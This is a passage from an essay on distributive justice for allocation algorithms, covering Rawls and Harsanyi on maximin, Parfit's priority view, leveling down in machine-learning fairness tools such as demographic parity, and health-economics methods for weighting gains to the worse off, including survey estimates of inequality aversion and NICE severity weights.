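The best-known objection to the utilitarian rule is that it ignores the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that a larger sum of advantages for many people can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve quote his diagnosis that utilitarians extend a principle of choice that suits one person to a whole society. One person can sensibly give up something today for a larger gain tomorrow because the same person bears the loss and receives the gain. But if Chitra goes without a call so that Asha can have one, Chitra receives none of Asha's gain.

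Rawls, drawing on Kant, makes a related objection that the utilitarian rule treats some people merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that denying people a resource they had no prior right to is not using them, and that even if it were, letting one person's minor need override another's important one would be worse. His reply seems right for phone calls, since no mother has a prior right to them. But Chitra still has no reason of her own to accept the result. The objection is a good reason to consider who bears the losses as well as the sum, but it doesn't settle which rule should replace the utilitarian one.

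### Maximin and its limits

Rawls asks what principles people would agree on in an "original position", where nobody knows their own wealth, social position or talents. He concludes that they would judge institutions by how well the worst off do, since anyone might turn out to be among them. He calls this rule the difference principle.

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, but he considered maximin an irrational way to choose. In his example, you can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin compares the worst cases, so you must refuse the Chicago job however unlikely a crash is. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answers that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He gives reasons for the first that do not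 depend on the second. If they succeed, the flight example is irrelevant, but Harsanyi also had examples about distribution.

In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, and that this is plainly wrong.

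Harsanyi's reading depends on how we measure welfare. Suppose both patients are 40, either will die now without the drug, and welfare means total years of life. Treating the healthy patient might give lifespans of (80, 40), and treating the cancer patient (40, 40.5). The minimum is 40 in both cases, so maximin is indifferent and leximin favors the healthy patient. Harsanyi's verdict follows if the cancer has already taken the equivalent of about two good years from the second patient. The welfare levels are then (80, 38) and (40, 38.5), so maximin favors the cancer patient, even though the drug would give that patient half a year and the healthy patient 40 years.

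So his general complaint still holds. Under maximin, the size of other people's losses does not matter as long as those people stay above the minimum. In the invented example of the three mothers, if each woman's chance of engaging counts as her welfare, an allocator using maximin would call Chitra, whose chance would rise from 5% to 15%, rather than Asha, whose chance would rise from 10% to 60%. It would still call Chitra if the call raised her chance only to 6%.

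Rawls replied that the criterion "is not meant to apply to small-scale situations", such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi quotes this defense in a postscript and calls it "singularly inept". He restates the antibiotic case as a national policy affecting several hundred thousand people, and asks whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asks how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

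That is a good reply if "small-scale" refers to the number of people, but Rawls may have meant a different kind of decision. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, notes that the difference principle covers only the basic structure of society. It also works alongside principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity, and it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not each individual. On this reading, SAHELI falls outside its scope even with 350,000 mothers, and a kidney allocator only repeats the doctor's choice many times.

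An operator therefore can't adopt maximin on Rawls's authority and needs a separate argument for it. The better arguments are practical. Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in problems such as income taxation, because it requires few detailed comparisons of people's utilities. An operator with only ordinal data has the same reason to use it. Even rough evidence about gains should be enough to spot the cases where maximin is dangerous because the worst off would get almost nothing from a resource that could do others a lot of good.

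### Priority without equality

Parfit starts from a case by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the city would give the healthy child a welfare of 20 and the disabled child 10, while the suburb would give them 25 and 9. Total welfare is therefore higher in the suburb, at 34 rather than 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called choosing the city an egalitarian decision.

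Parfit suggests a different reason, the Priority View, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares it to altitude. People high up a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, the disabled child's claim depends on that child's own level of welfare, not on the gap between the children. Someone who thinks the gap itself is bad must accept that closing it by leveling down is good in one way, and Parfit's view avoids this.

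The difference also affects what data an allocator needs. A prioritarian can ignore people whom the decision doesn't affect, like the third group in the earlier example. An egalitarian who cares about inequality across the whole population also needs to know how well off those people are, because helping a mother may narrow the gap between her and some people but widen it between her and others.

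Parfit also separates priority for worse-off people from priority for urgent needs. Suppose a health budget can pay either for slight relief from a painful illness that afflicts the rich or for seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to the relief. Someone who still funds the treatment puts urgent needs first, even though the patients are better off overall. Parfit does not find this view absurd, but it differs from his own. A hospital that ranks patients by the severity of their current illness may therefore not be following a prioritarian rule.

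In *Prioritarianism* (2019), the legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug give the view a more formal basis, defending it as a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity and three other conditions. According to *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, only prioritarian rankings satisfy all of these conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
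| Pigou-Dalton | Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap, loses nothing on the way and leaves everyone else as they were | Utilitarian |
| Separability | People whose welfare is the same in both outcomes make no difference to the ranking | The mix of average and minimum |
| Continuity | A small enough change in people's welfare never reverses a ranking | Leximin |

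Leximin fails the last condition because it ranks (1, 100) above (1, 5) but (0.999, 100) below (1, 5). A utilitarian will reject the first condition because it assumes the disputed priority for the worse off. The conditions still help locate the disagreement, since anyone who thinks that a lossless transfer to someone worse off makes things better has rejected the utilitarian rule, whatever they think about harder cases.

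This argument doesn't fix the value of γ. Every value above 0 satisfies the three conditions, and Parfit concedes that to decide how much priority to give, "we must simply use our judgement". Agreeing about a case like Nagel's sets only a lower limit on γ, and that limit depends on the figures used. If we take Parfit's figures literally, which he warns against, the Atkinson formula favours the city only when γ is above about 1.9. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a version in which the children have 60 and 39 in the city and 70 and 30 in the suburb, and there any γ above about 0.17 is enough. Two parents could both choose the city in that version even if one's value for γ were ten times the other's.

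Utilitarians and prioritarians both have to use judgment. Harsanyi admits that equally intelligent and well-informed utilitarians can disagree, because comparisons of welfare and predictions of consequences are uncertain. Prioritarians must also choose a value for γ, though test cases can narrow the range. In the example of the three mothers, Asha gets the call under the prioritarian rule when γ is below about 1.5, and Chitra gets it when γ is higher. If a call would raise Chitra's chance only from 5% to 6%, the switch comes at about 2.8. Anyone who finds it absurd to pass over Asha for that one percentage point has to keep γ below about 2.8.

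### Priority under risk

Allocators act on predictions, so a prioritarian must decide whether the extra weight applies to expected or final welfare, which is the checklist's question about forecasts and results. For example, an allocator might have to choose between a sure welfare of 7 and an even chance of 0 or 16. At γ = 0.5, the rule uses square roots.

| What the rule weights | Sure 7 | Even chance of 0 or 16 | Choice |
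|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | √7 = 2.65 | √8 = 2.83 | The gamble |
| Final welfare | √7 = 2.65 | ½ · √0 + ½ · √16 = 2 | The sure 7 |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to weighting final welfare when only one person is involved. In their example, a girl called Cathy has an even chance of developing a disability. Her family can live in the city, where her welfare will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she doesn't, or in the suburb, where it will be 70 or 30. Her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so a parent who thought only of Cathy would choose the suburb. A rule that weights final welfare picks the city for any γ above about 0.17, against the expected interests of the only person affected.

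Otsuka and Voorhoeve also object that prioritarians who apply such a rule treat Cathy's two possible futures like two children with competing claims. They consider this the opposite of the mistake Rawls attributed to utilitarians, which was to reason about many people as if they were one.

Weighting expected welfare gives the right answer for Cathy but a questionable one in other cases. Suppose a family has two children, Frank and Gwyneth, and exactly one of them will develop the disability, with equal chances. Each child's expected welfare is again 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so the rule picks the suburb. Yet the parents know that the suburb will leave one child at 30 and the other at 70, while the city would leave them at 39 and 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city in this case.

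Parfit (2012) replies with a similar case in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, has a welfare of 10 and the other has 80, but we do not know which is which. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20 or whoever is at 80 to 91. The second act gives each man a higher expected gain, 5.5 instead of 5, but we know it will do nothing for the man who is badly off. Parfit concludes that it can be right to choose an act that gives everyone a lower expected benefit, because we may know that this act will be better for whoever is worst off.

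He also proposed a hybrid that gives some weight to both expected and final welfare. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this more plausible than either pure version but point out that it can still go against Cathy's interests. They also think it responds too weakly to competing claims. Unlike Frank and Gwyneth, two children who will either both be healthy or both be disabled never compete with each other.

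Most allocators are closer to Parfit's case than to Cathy's. If 1,000 people each face a separate even chance of 0 or 16, about 500 of them will end up at 0. The planner can be almost certain of this without knowing who they will be. A doctor choosing a treatment that affects only one patient should take the objection about Cathy seriously, but it carries much less weight for an operator ranking thousands of people.

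A pluralist defense of the view, also titled *Prioritarianism* (2019), accepts that one-person and many-person cases differ but attributes the difference to autonomy, which matters when the risk falls within one person's life. Prioritarians can value autonomy as well as welfare. The article adds that Otsuka and Voorhoeve have to assume we know nothing about the person's own attitudes. An operator can often ask recipients how they feel about a risk, which seems better than inferring their attitudes from a formula.

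Each way of handling risk violates a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Weighting final welfare violates Ex Ante Pareto, as Cathy's case shows. Weighting expected welfare violates the first premise, because it can rank a gamble above all of its possible results. For example, if the rule adds up the square roots of each person's expected welfare, a coin toss between (1, 12) and (12, 1) scores 5.10, although each result scores only 4.46.

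For an allocator like SAHELI, this decision would change the call list. When each week is recorded as a zero or a one, a rule that weights final welfare counts a percentage point of probability the same for every mother, and the call goes to Asha. Under a rule that weights the predicted chances, the call goes to Chitra once γ passes 1.5. A designer can therefore give priority to the worse off even with yes-or-no data, but the basis is weak because the chances are a model's estimates. A better-informed model would push them toward 0% or 100%, which could change the order of priority even if nothing about the mothers had changed.

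### What reasonable disagreement implies

People can follow these arguments and still disagree because they start from different ideals. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls built his thought experiment to represent autonomy and reciprocity, that Harsanyi built his to represent an impersonal concern for everyone, and that their dispute was not really about a technical point of decision theory. The debate between equality and priority also continues. Otsuka, one of the priority view's main critics, discovered a case that seems to favor that view over egalitarianism, and O'Brien (2026) examines it in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off*.

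People who disagree about γ can still reject some rules. They can agree, for example, that one point for Chitra should not outweigh fifty for Asha, or that nobody should use the Atkinson formula on data without a true zero. Rawls wrote that all moral theories are presumably mistaken in places and that we should look for the best approximation overall. Harsanyi answered that counterexamples to a theory's basic principles are a serious problem for it. An operator can apply both points by running each rule on real cases and dropping any rule whose results nobody would defend to the people who lose.

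The disagreement also doesn't establish who may choose the rule. If someone had proved one rule correct, there would be a case for letting the experts program it. Without such a proof, a designer who knows the theorems has no special authority over how much more a gain to Chitra should count than a gain to Asha. An operator who sincerely believes in maximin also holds only one of several reasonable views, and the mothers who would lose calls because of it may hold another. The right to choose has to come from something other than a defensible opinion, such as a public mandate or a duty to answer to the people affected.

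## Rule out settings that level down

Before choosing a rule, an operator can reject allocations that hurt some people and help nobody. In the two-group example, giving both units to group 1 produces welfare levels of (5, 4). If the planner instead gives group 1 one and a half units and discards the other half, the result is (4, 4). The groups are now equal, but group 1 has lost a point and group 2 has gained nothing. Reducing inequality by making the better off worse off while nobody gains is called leveling down.

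### The objection and the replies

Parfit used such cases to challenge the view that inequality is bad in itself, apart from effects such as envy or loss of self-respect. On that view, removing inequality is always an improvement in one respect, however it happens. It would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though this would not help those who are already blind. Many people find that absurd. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

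Parfit did not object to every loss for the better off. In one of his examples, all babies are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons can move one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. He was inclined to think a policy of doing so would be justified. The sighted twin would lose an eye, but the other would gain sight. Blinding the sighted twin would make the two just as equal but would benefit no one.

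Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can answer that they would never level down. Parfit calls them Moderates. Strong Egalitarians think equality can be worth having on balance even when it benefits nobody. To show that the moderate view is a real position, Parfit compares three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 100; in the second, half the people are at 100 and half at 200; in the third, half are at 70 and half at 200. A Moderate must rank the second above the first, because nobody loses, but can rank the third below the first.

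A simple formula gives these verdicts. It treats each half as one person, adds up their welfare and subtracts c times the gap between them. The scores are 200 for everyone at 100, 300 − 100c for half at 100 and half at 200, and 270 − 130c for half at 70 and half at 200. The formula matches the Moderate's verdicts when c is between about 0.54 and 1. Above 1, it ranks everyone at 100 above half at 100 and half at 200, which is leveling down. A designer can therefore value equality for its own sake without choosing to level down, as long as the weight on equality is small enough. With more than two people, the limit depends on how the formula measures inequality.

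The remaining objection to Moderates is that they see something good in leveling down, even if they would never do it. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that leveling down is good in some respect in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks undeserved inequality is unfair, so a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, though he would not blind anybody. In his view, the objection gets its force from a premise he calls the Slogan: one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone.

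Temkin has two main counterexamples. In the first, a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. Using up the resources harms none of the children who are born, since they would not otherwise have existed, yet most people think it is the worse policy. In the second, the wicked fare better in the afterlife than the saints. Temkin thinks this is worse than an afterlife in which everyone gets what they deserve, even if nobody is worse off. The philosopher John Broome answered that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin then imagines an afterlife with only sinners, who all fare splendidly. He still sees an injustice, and it can hardly be bad for them.

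These cases are good reasons to doubt the Slogan as a general principle. But in his 2012 article, Parfit replied that the objection does not depend on it. Someone can believe that keeping a promise is good even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in a misfortune that makes everyone equally badly off. The objection then survives, but it rests on a judgment about the case itself, which Temkin does not share. He had already written that "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". Whether equality has value in itself therefore remains disputed, but this does not affect the choice here, because neither of them would choose (4, 4) over (5, 4).

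Temkin also presents an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that the priority view has a related problem. Suppose a planner can raise one person from 1 to 2 or another from 10 to 11. Either change would give the same benefit, but prioritarians think the first improves the outcome more, and that extra improvement isn't an extra benefit to anyone. Prioritarians therefore cannot reject equality on the ground that everything good must be good for someone. Persson's argument succeeds against that objection to equality, but it doesn't show that a prioritarian rule would ever level down, because the prioritarian score always falls when one person loses and nobody gains.

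### What each rule does with (4, 4)

| Rule | Score of (5, 4) | Score of (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9 | 8 | (5, 4) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 3.00 | 2.77 | (5, 4) |
| Leximin | 4, then 5 | 4, then 4 | (5, 4) |
| Plain maximin | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Sum minus twice the gap | 7 | 8 | (4, 4) |
| Equal outcomes required | Not allowed | Allowed | (4, 4) |

The prioritarian choice is the same at every γ. The objection therefore counts against equality requirements, heavy penalties for inequality and careless use of maximin. It doesn't help in choosing among the utilitarian rule, the prioritarian rule and leximin.

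Plain maximin can waste much more than half a unit. If the resource cannot reach the worst-off group, all allocations tie, including leaving both units in a storeroom, and software that maximizes only the minimum could return any of them. Leximin solves this problem, as does a second step that picks the largest sum among the tied options.

An operator can't settle the tie by citing Rawls. Parfit found three different answers in *A Theory of Justice* to a case in which one person can gain without affecting the other. In one passage, Rawls prefers equality unless both people can gain. A diagram in the same section shows the two outcomes as equally good. Later in that section, Rawls says his principle is compatible with efficiency, which favors the unequal outcome. Parfit thinks the third answer is Rawls's true view, because people in the original position want as much as they can get for themselves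 and don't care how they compare with others.

Requiring equal outcomes is not always wasteful. If the planner can divide the units freely, it can bring both groups to 4.67 by giving about 1.83 units to group 1 and 0.17 to group 2. Compared with (5, 4), group 1 loses and group 2 gains, so this is a transfer. Requiring equality becomes wasteful when the planner has nothing left to transfer. With only one unit to share, giving it to group 1 leads to (3, 4). Group 2 is at 4 without any help, so the groups can become equal only if someone makes group 2 worse off.

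### How fairness software lowers a group's rate

Developers can level down without meaning to. Many fairness tools for machine learning compare a rate across groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a positive decision, such as an offer of screening. Equal opportunity requires equal recall for each group. In cancer screening, recall is the share of future cancer patients whom the system flags.

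Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why enforcing such rates often levels down. Requiring equal rates does not determine what the rate should be. Demographic parity, for example, holds if everybody gets a positive decision, if nobody does, or if the same share of each group does. Developers usually choose among these options by accuracy. Changing decisions about people the classifier is unsure about lowers accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close the gap is usually to accept some people it narrowly refused in the lower-rate group and refuse some it narrowly accepted in the higher-rate group.

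They illustrate the harm with an imaginary system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary checks. Eventually the developers decide that losing any more accuracy would be unacceptable, but a gap remains. The software can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients will then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

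For a real demonstration, the researchers used the Adult dataset, a common test in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They first ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, with deeper decision trees so that the model could treat the groups differently. Enforcing demographic parity raised the rate of positive predictions for women and lowered it for men. This does not prove leveling down, because the men's loss could have been necessary for the women's gain. So they compared several settings, using a tool that can adjust each group's cutoff separately.

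| Setting | Women's rate | Men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | Much lower than men's | Original rate |
| Demographic parity | Higher | Lower, to match women's |
| Partial leveling up | Same as under demographic parity | Original rate |
| Full leveling up | Equal to men's original rate | Original rate |

Partial leveling up gives women everything demographic parity gave them without taking anything from men, so the cut in the men's rate was unnecessary. Demographic parity was also the only setting that made predictions about men less accurate. Full leveling up reduces accuracy more than partial leveling up does, and the choice between them depends on how a wrong positive decision affects people.

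Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality requirements with minimum rate constraints. Every group's rate must reach a chosen level, so lowering a higher rate never helps meet the requirement. As they raised the minimum on the Adult data, the women's rate climbed until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and they argue against choosing it for mathematical convenience.

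The demonstration has limits. Its curves come from the model's training data, because new data would have added noise. Positive predictions in this dataset also don't give anyone anything, and the model can make any number of them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that leveling down can sometimes serve a purpose. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Nobody gained right away, but the county aimed to extend marriage to more couples. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents use them together. A developer who lowers one group's rate as a temporary step should therefore be able to say who will gain from it later. They find that people who enforce fairness measures rarely offer such a justification.

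### Leveling up on a fixed budget

An allocator can make only a limited number of positive decisions. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), including Mittelstadt and Russell, examine how this limit affects leveling up. Suppose health workers have 300 calls for 1,000 mothers, 600 in group A and 400 in group B.

| Setting | Calls to group A | Calls to group B | Total |
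|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 240 (40%) | 60 (15%) | 300 |
| Minimum rate of 20% | 220 (37%) | 80 (20%) | 300 |
| Minimum rate of 30% | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 300 |
| Equal rates with 60 calls unused | 144 (24%) | 96 (24%) | 240 |
| Group B raised to 40% | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) | 400 |

With 300 calls, any increase for group B must come from group A. Group A loses calls, but this isn't leveling down, because mothers in group B get them. The lower of the two groups' rates can't exceed the overall rate of 30%, which is their average weighted by group size. Leaving 60 calls unused is leveling down, because both groups would do better at 30%. A check of the gap alone would approve either setting.

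Goethals and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a group's harm always falls when more of its members get the resource, and the planner minimizes the largest group harm on a fixed budget. Then all groups end up with equal harm, because any unused resource could help the worst-off group, and any group doing better than the rest could give up some of its share to help too. Under these conditions, leveling up as far as possible, maximin and equality all lead to the same allocation.

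The proof assumes that the better-off group has something to give up. This is true of selection rates and recall, which are zero for any group that gets nothing, but not always of welfare. In the one-unit case, (3, 4) has the highest possible minimum but is still unequal. An operator can therefore rely on the result for shares of calls, but not for the mothers' welfare.

Goethals and colleagues also measured how much precision, the share of selected people who belong to the target category, falls when rates must be equal across groups but the total number of people selected stays the same. They averaged the loss over selections of 1% to 100% of the population. Equal selection rates lowered precision by 2.5 percentage points on the Adult data, 6.9 on a set of celebrity photos and 0.1 on a set of skin images. Equal recall lowered it by only 0.9 points on the Adult data. The loss varied widely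 with the share of people selected. On four of the six datasets, it was largest when only a few people could be selected, so an operator with a scarce resource should measure the loss for the share it can select.

The last row of the table shows another option, which is to add 100 calls. Group B could then reach 40% without any loss to group A. Goethals and colleagues note that adding resources for a disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking them from others.

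### Newer tests

Earlier studies found that some methods for reducing bias in image and language tasks level down, making performance worse for every group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also happens with data in tables, such as credit and medical records. They ran eight methods on 44 tasks and usually found a trade-off between groups. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%.

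Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, but their next experiment suggests that the losses were avoidable. When they applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, that group still gained, the advantaged group kept its benefits, and overall performance stayed about the same. This supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument. However, the overall selection rate rose by an average of 0.01. For an allocator that ranks 20,000 mothers for 1,000 calls, that increase would mean 200 extra calls, a fifth of the budget.

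In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make its ad allocator show each housing ad to an audience more similar to the mix of people eligible to see it. The agreed measure compares each group's share of the times the ad appears with its share of eligible users. If men and women each make up half of eligible users, but an ad appears 400 times to men and 600 times to women, the measure is 10%. Showing the ad to women 200 fewer times reduces the measure to zero without showing the ad to men any more often.

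Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that the settlement allows this kind of leveling down. They ran pairs of identical ads with and without Meta's correction and found that it reduced the differences the settlement measures, but the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money. When they instead split an ad's budget, which an ordinary advertiser could do, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

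### Compare each setting with its alternatives

An operator can run a similar comparison before adopting a setting. Staff should list the allocations the budget permits, including those that other rules would produce, and record each group's result as well as the gap between groups.

Some proposed safeguards are too weak to rule out leveling down. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) warns that equal selection rates can widen differences between groups over time. It proposes limiting the gap between the groups' average scores after the policy takes effect. Looking at later results is an improvement, but a limit of zero would still permit (4, 4) and forbid (5, 4).

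Other safeguards are too strong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equality only if it leaves no group worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. This prevents leveling down, but on a fixed budget it can also prevent transfers between groups. For example, starting from the utilitarian choice of (1, 12), moving one unit to group 1 gives (3, 8). The safeguard would forbid this move because it makes group 2 worse off. A good test should reject losses that help nobody and leave transfers open to debate.

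Staff may not need complete data to find a better option. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies algorithms whose developers see outcomes for only some people. If an algorithm fails the paper's test for the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, a single alternative can reduce errors for both groups without increasing the disparity between them. The result concerns prediction errors, so an operator would still have to check how those errors affect people's welfare.

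The test should also use final welfare rather than expected welfare where possible. In Parfit's case of Tom and Ted, a test based on expected welfare would reject helping whichever man is badly off, even though that man is certain to benefit. An operator can use simulations to estimate how many people will end up at each level.

A group's average can fall while some members gain, so staff should check individual results before they reject a setting. They should reject the setting, whichever rule produced it, if another allocation within the budget would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

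## How public health bodies set and justify priority for the worse off

An operator that has ruled out leveling down must still decide how much extra weight to give a gain to a worse-off person. Public health bodies have faced this question for years, under fixed budgets and critical scrutiny. Some researchers have surveyed the public to estimate γ, and some agencies have written weights for the sickest patients into official rules. Their experience also helps in judging who should make the choice.

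### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Health economists usually compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality. One year in full health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at half of full health. Adding up QALYs without regard to who gets them is the utilitarian rule applied to health.

Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, describe a method that also keeps track of who gains:

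1. Estimate how many healthy years a person in each group can expect over a lifetime. This covers the whole population and not only the patients, because the money could have helped anyone.
2. Estimate how much health each group would gain from the program. One group may gain less because fewer of its members take up the offer.
3. Subtract the health that each group loses because the money is no longer available for other care.
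4. Decide which differences in health are unfair. An analyst who thinks that women's longer lives are not unfair to men removes that difference from the figures.
5. Drop any program that leaves health less equal than another one does without producing more of it.
6. Compare the remaining programs with a formula that gives priority to the worse off.

The last step often uses the Atkinson formula. Health economists call γ the inequality aversion parameter and write it as ε.

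An invented example shows how the ranking of two programs can flip. People in one group of 1,000 can expect 62 healthy years, and people in another group of 1,000 can expect 74. Programs A and B each cost £6 million. If the health service could otherwise buy a QALY for £20,000, other patients lose 300 QALYs for each program it funds. The analyst assumes that the two groups share this loss equally.

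| QALYs | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, before the cost to others | 250 | 450 | 700 |
| Program A, net | 100 | 300 | **400** |
| Program B, before the cost to others | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Program B, net | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Program A produces more health in total. Compared with A, Program B gives the worse-off group 100 more QALYs and the better-off group 200 fewer, so B is preferred if a QALY for the worse-off group counts more than twice as much as one for the better-off group. Under the Atkinson formula, it counts (74/62)^γ times as much, which exceeds 2 when γ is above about 3.9.

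The third step can matter as much as γ. If all the cuts fell on services for the worse-off group, that group's net result would be −50 under Program A and 50 under Program B, so Program A would leave the group less healthy than no program would.

Asaria and colleagues applied the method to bowel cancer screening in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) mails test kits to people aged 60 to 74. Using pilot data, they estimated that among areas with fewer residents of South Asian origin, 66% of men in the least deprived areas returned the kit, compared with 42% in the most deprived. They compared two kinds of reminder. A basic letter to everyone would cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. A more elaborate one, sent only to deprived areas and areas with many South Asian residents, would cost £7 and raise uptake there by 12 points. Both uptake gains are rough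 estimates from similar programs elsewhere.

Having no screening was the most equal option on every measure tested, because screening helps the people who use it, and they tend to be healthier already. But every group was healthier with screening and the universal letter, so scrapping the program for equality would be leveling down. That left a choice between the universal and targeted reminder letters. The universal letter produced 1,000 more QALYs per million people, or about nine hours of healthy life each. The targeted letter did more for the most deprived, and became the better choice when γ was above 8.

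That result depends on assumptions that most readers of a policy summary would never see. Asaria and colleagues assume that costs are shared equally, which they call "convenient but not evidence based". When they assigned all the costs to the least healthy group instead, the option of no screening came out best at γ = 30. They also tried all eight ways of judging whether differences by deprivation, ethnicity and sex are unfair. At γ = 30, the targeted letter won only in the four that treat differences by deprivation as unfair. So an official who picks a high γ but does not regard differences by deprivation as unfair would choose the same letter as a utilitarian.

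### Asking the public

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, tried to find out what γ the public would choose, using an online survey with usable answers from 244 people. Respondents first watched an animated video that presented different viewpoints, to encourage them to think before answering. They learned that the richest fifth of the population can expect about 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth about 62. They then made seven choices between two programs. The first program always gave the rich seven more years and the poor three. The second gave the rich three more years and the poor eight at first, but the poor's gain shrank with each choice. The researchers inferred each person's γ from the point where that person switched programs or called them equally good.

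| Type of respondent | Share | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rich | 15.6% | Larger gains for the better off |
| Health maximizers | 2.9% | The largest total (the utilitarian rule) |
| Weighted prioritarians | 51.0% | Extra weight for the worse off |
| Maximin | 3.5% | Whatever helps the worst off most |
| Egalitarians | 27.0% | Equality, even at a cost to the worst off |

The median γ was 10.95. At the starting levels of 62 and 74, a small gain to the poorest fifth would count about seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. If the NHS adopted this figure, it would send the targeted letter.

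The estimate of γ = 10.95 is less exact than it looks. By the Atkinson scores, a person with this γ would be indifferent between the two programs if the second gave the poor 3.5 years. This person would take four years from the rich to give the poor six more months. If the point of indifference were 4 years, γ would be about 7.4, and the NHS would go back to the universal letter. At 3.25 years, γ would be about 14.5. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95, but this only means that the median respondent fell into the same answer category every time the researchers resampled their data.

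More than a quarter of the respondents held egalitarian views that the test for leveling down would rule out. Excluding these respondents would either lower the median or leave it unchanged. A body that wants to use public opinion therefore has to decide first whether to count views it would reject as policy.

Answers also vary with how researchers ask. Robson and colleagues report that an earlier English study found a γ of 28.9. They suggest that answers were more extreme there because respondents had no video to slow them down, faced an interviewer in person, and answered questions that used half-year steps. In two Spanish studies, the median respondent chose the more equal program every time, so no finite γ fitted. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, found support for reducing inequality in 11 of them. Support was stronger when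 the questions described the groups as rich and poor than when they used neutral labels. People may be responding to the injustice of class differences as well as to the difference in health, and although that concern is reasonable, γ does not measure it.

Surveys agree on some points. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a median γ of 9.1 from a survey of 440 people. Although γ was lower than in England, the implied weight for the poorest fifth was slightly higher, at 7.2, because the gap between the groups was wider.

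Each value of γ applies only to the scale its survey used. Layard and Oparina found 0.48 for life satisfaction, far below the 10.95 for healthy years. Average healthy years differ by less than a fifth between rich and poor in England, so γ has to be large on that scale before it has much effect. If ARMMAN used 10.95 in an allocator that counts weeks of listening, one more week for a mother who had listened for 10 weeks would count almost 2,000 times as much as one more week for a mother who had listened for 20. An operator that wants to use a survey should ask about its own resource, with its own numbers, and show people the trade-offs that follow from their answers.

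### Severity weights in three countries

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the NHS has to fund. Its committees normally count every quality-adjusted life year (QALY) equally, but they can give more weight to gains for patients with severe illnesses. The current manual for technology appraisals, updated in March 2026, gives two measures of severity. Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs that patients lose under existing care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. Proportional shortfall is the same loss as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise have had. If the two measures give different weights, the committee applies the higher one to the QALYs gained.

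| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

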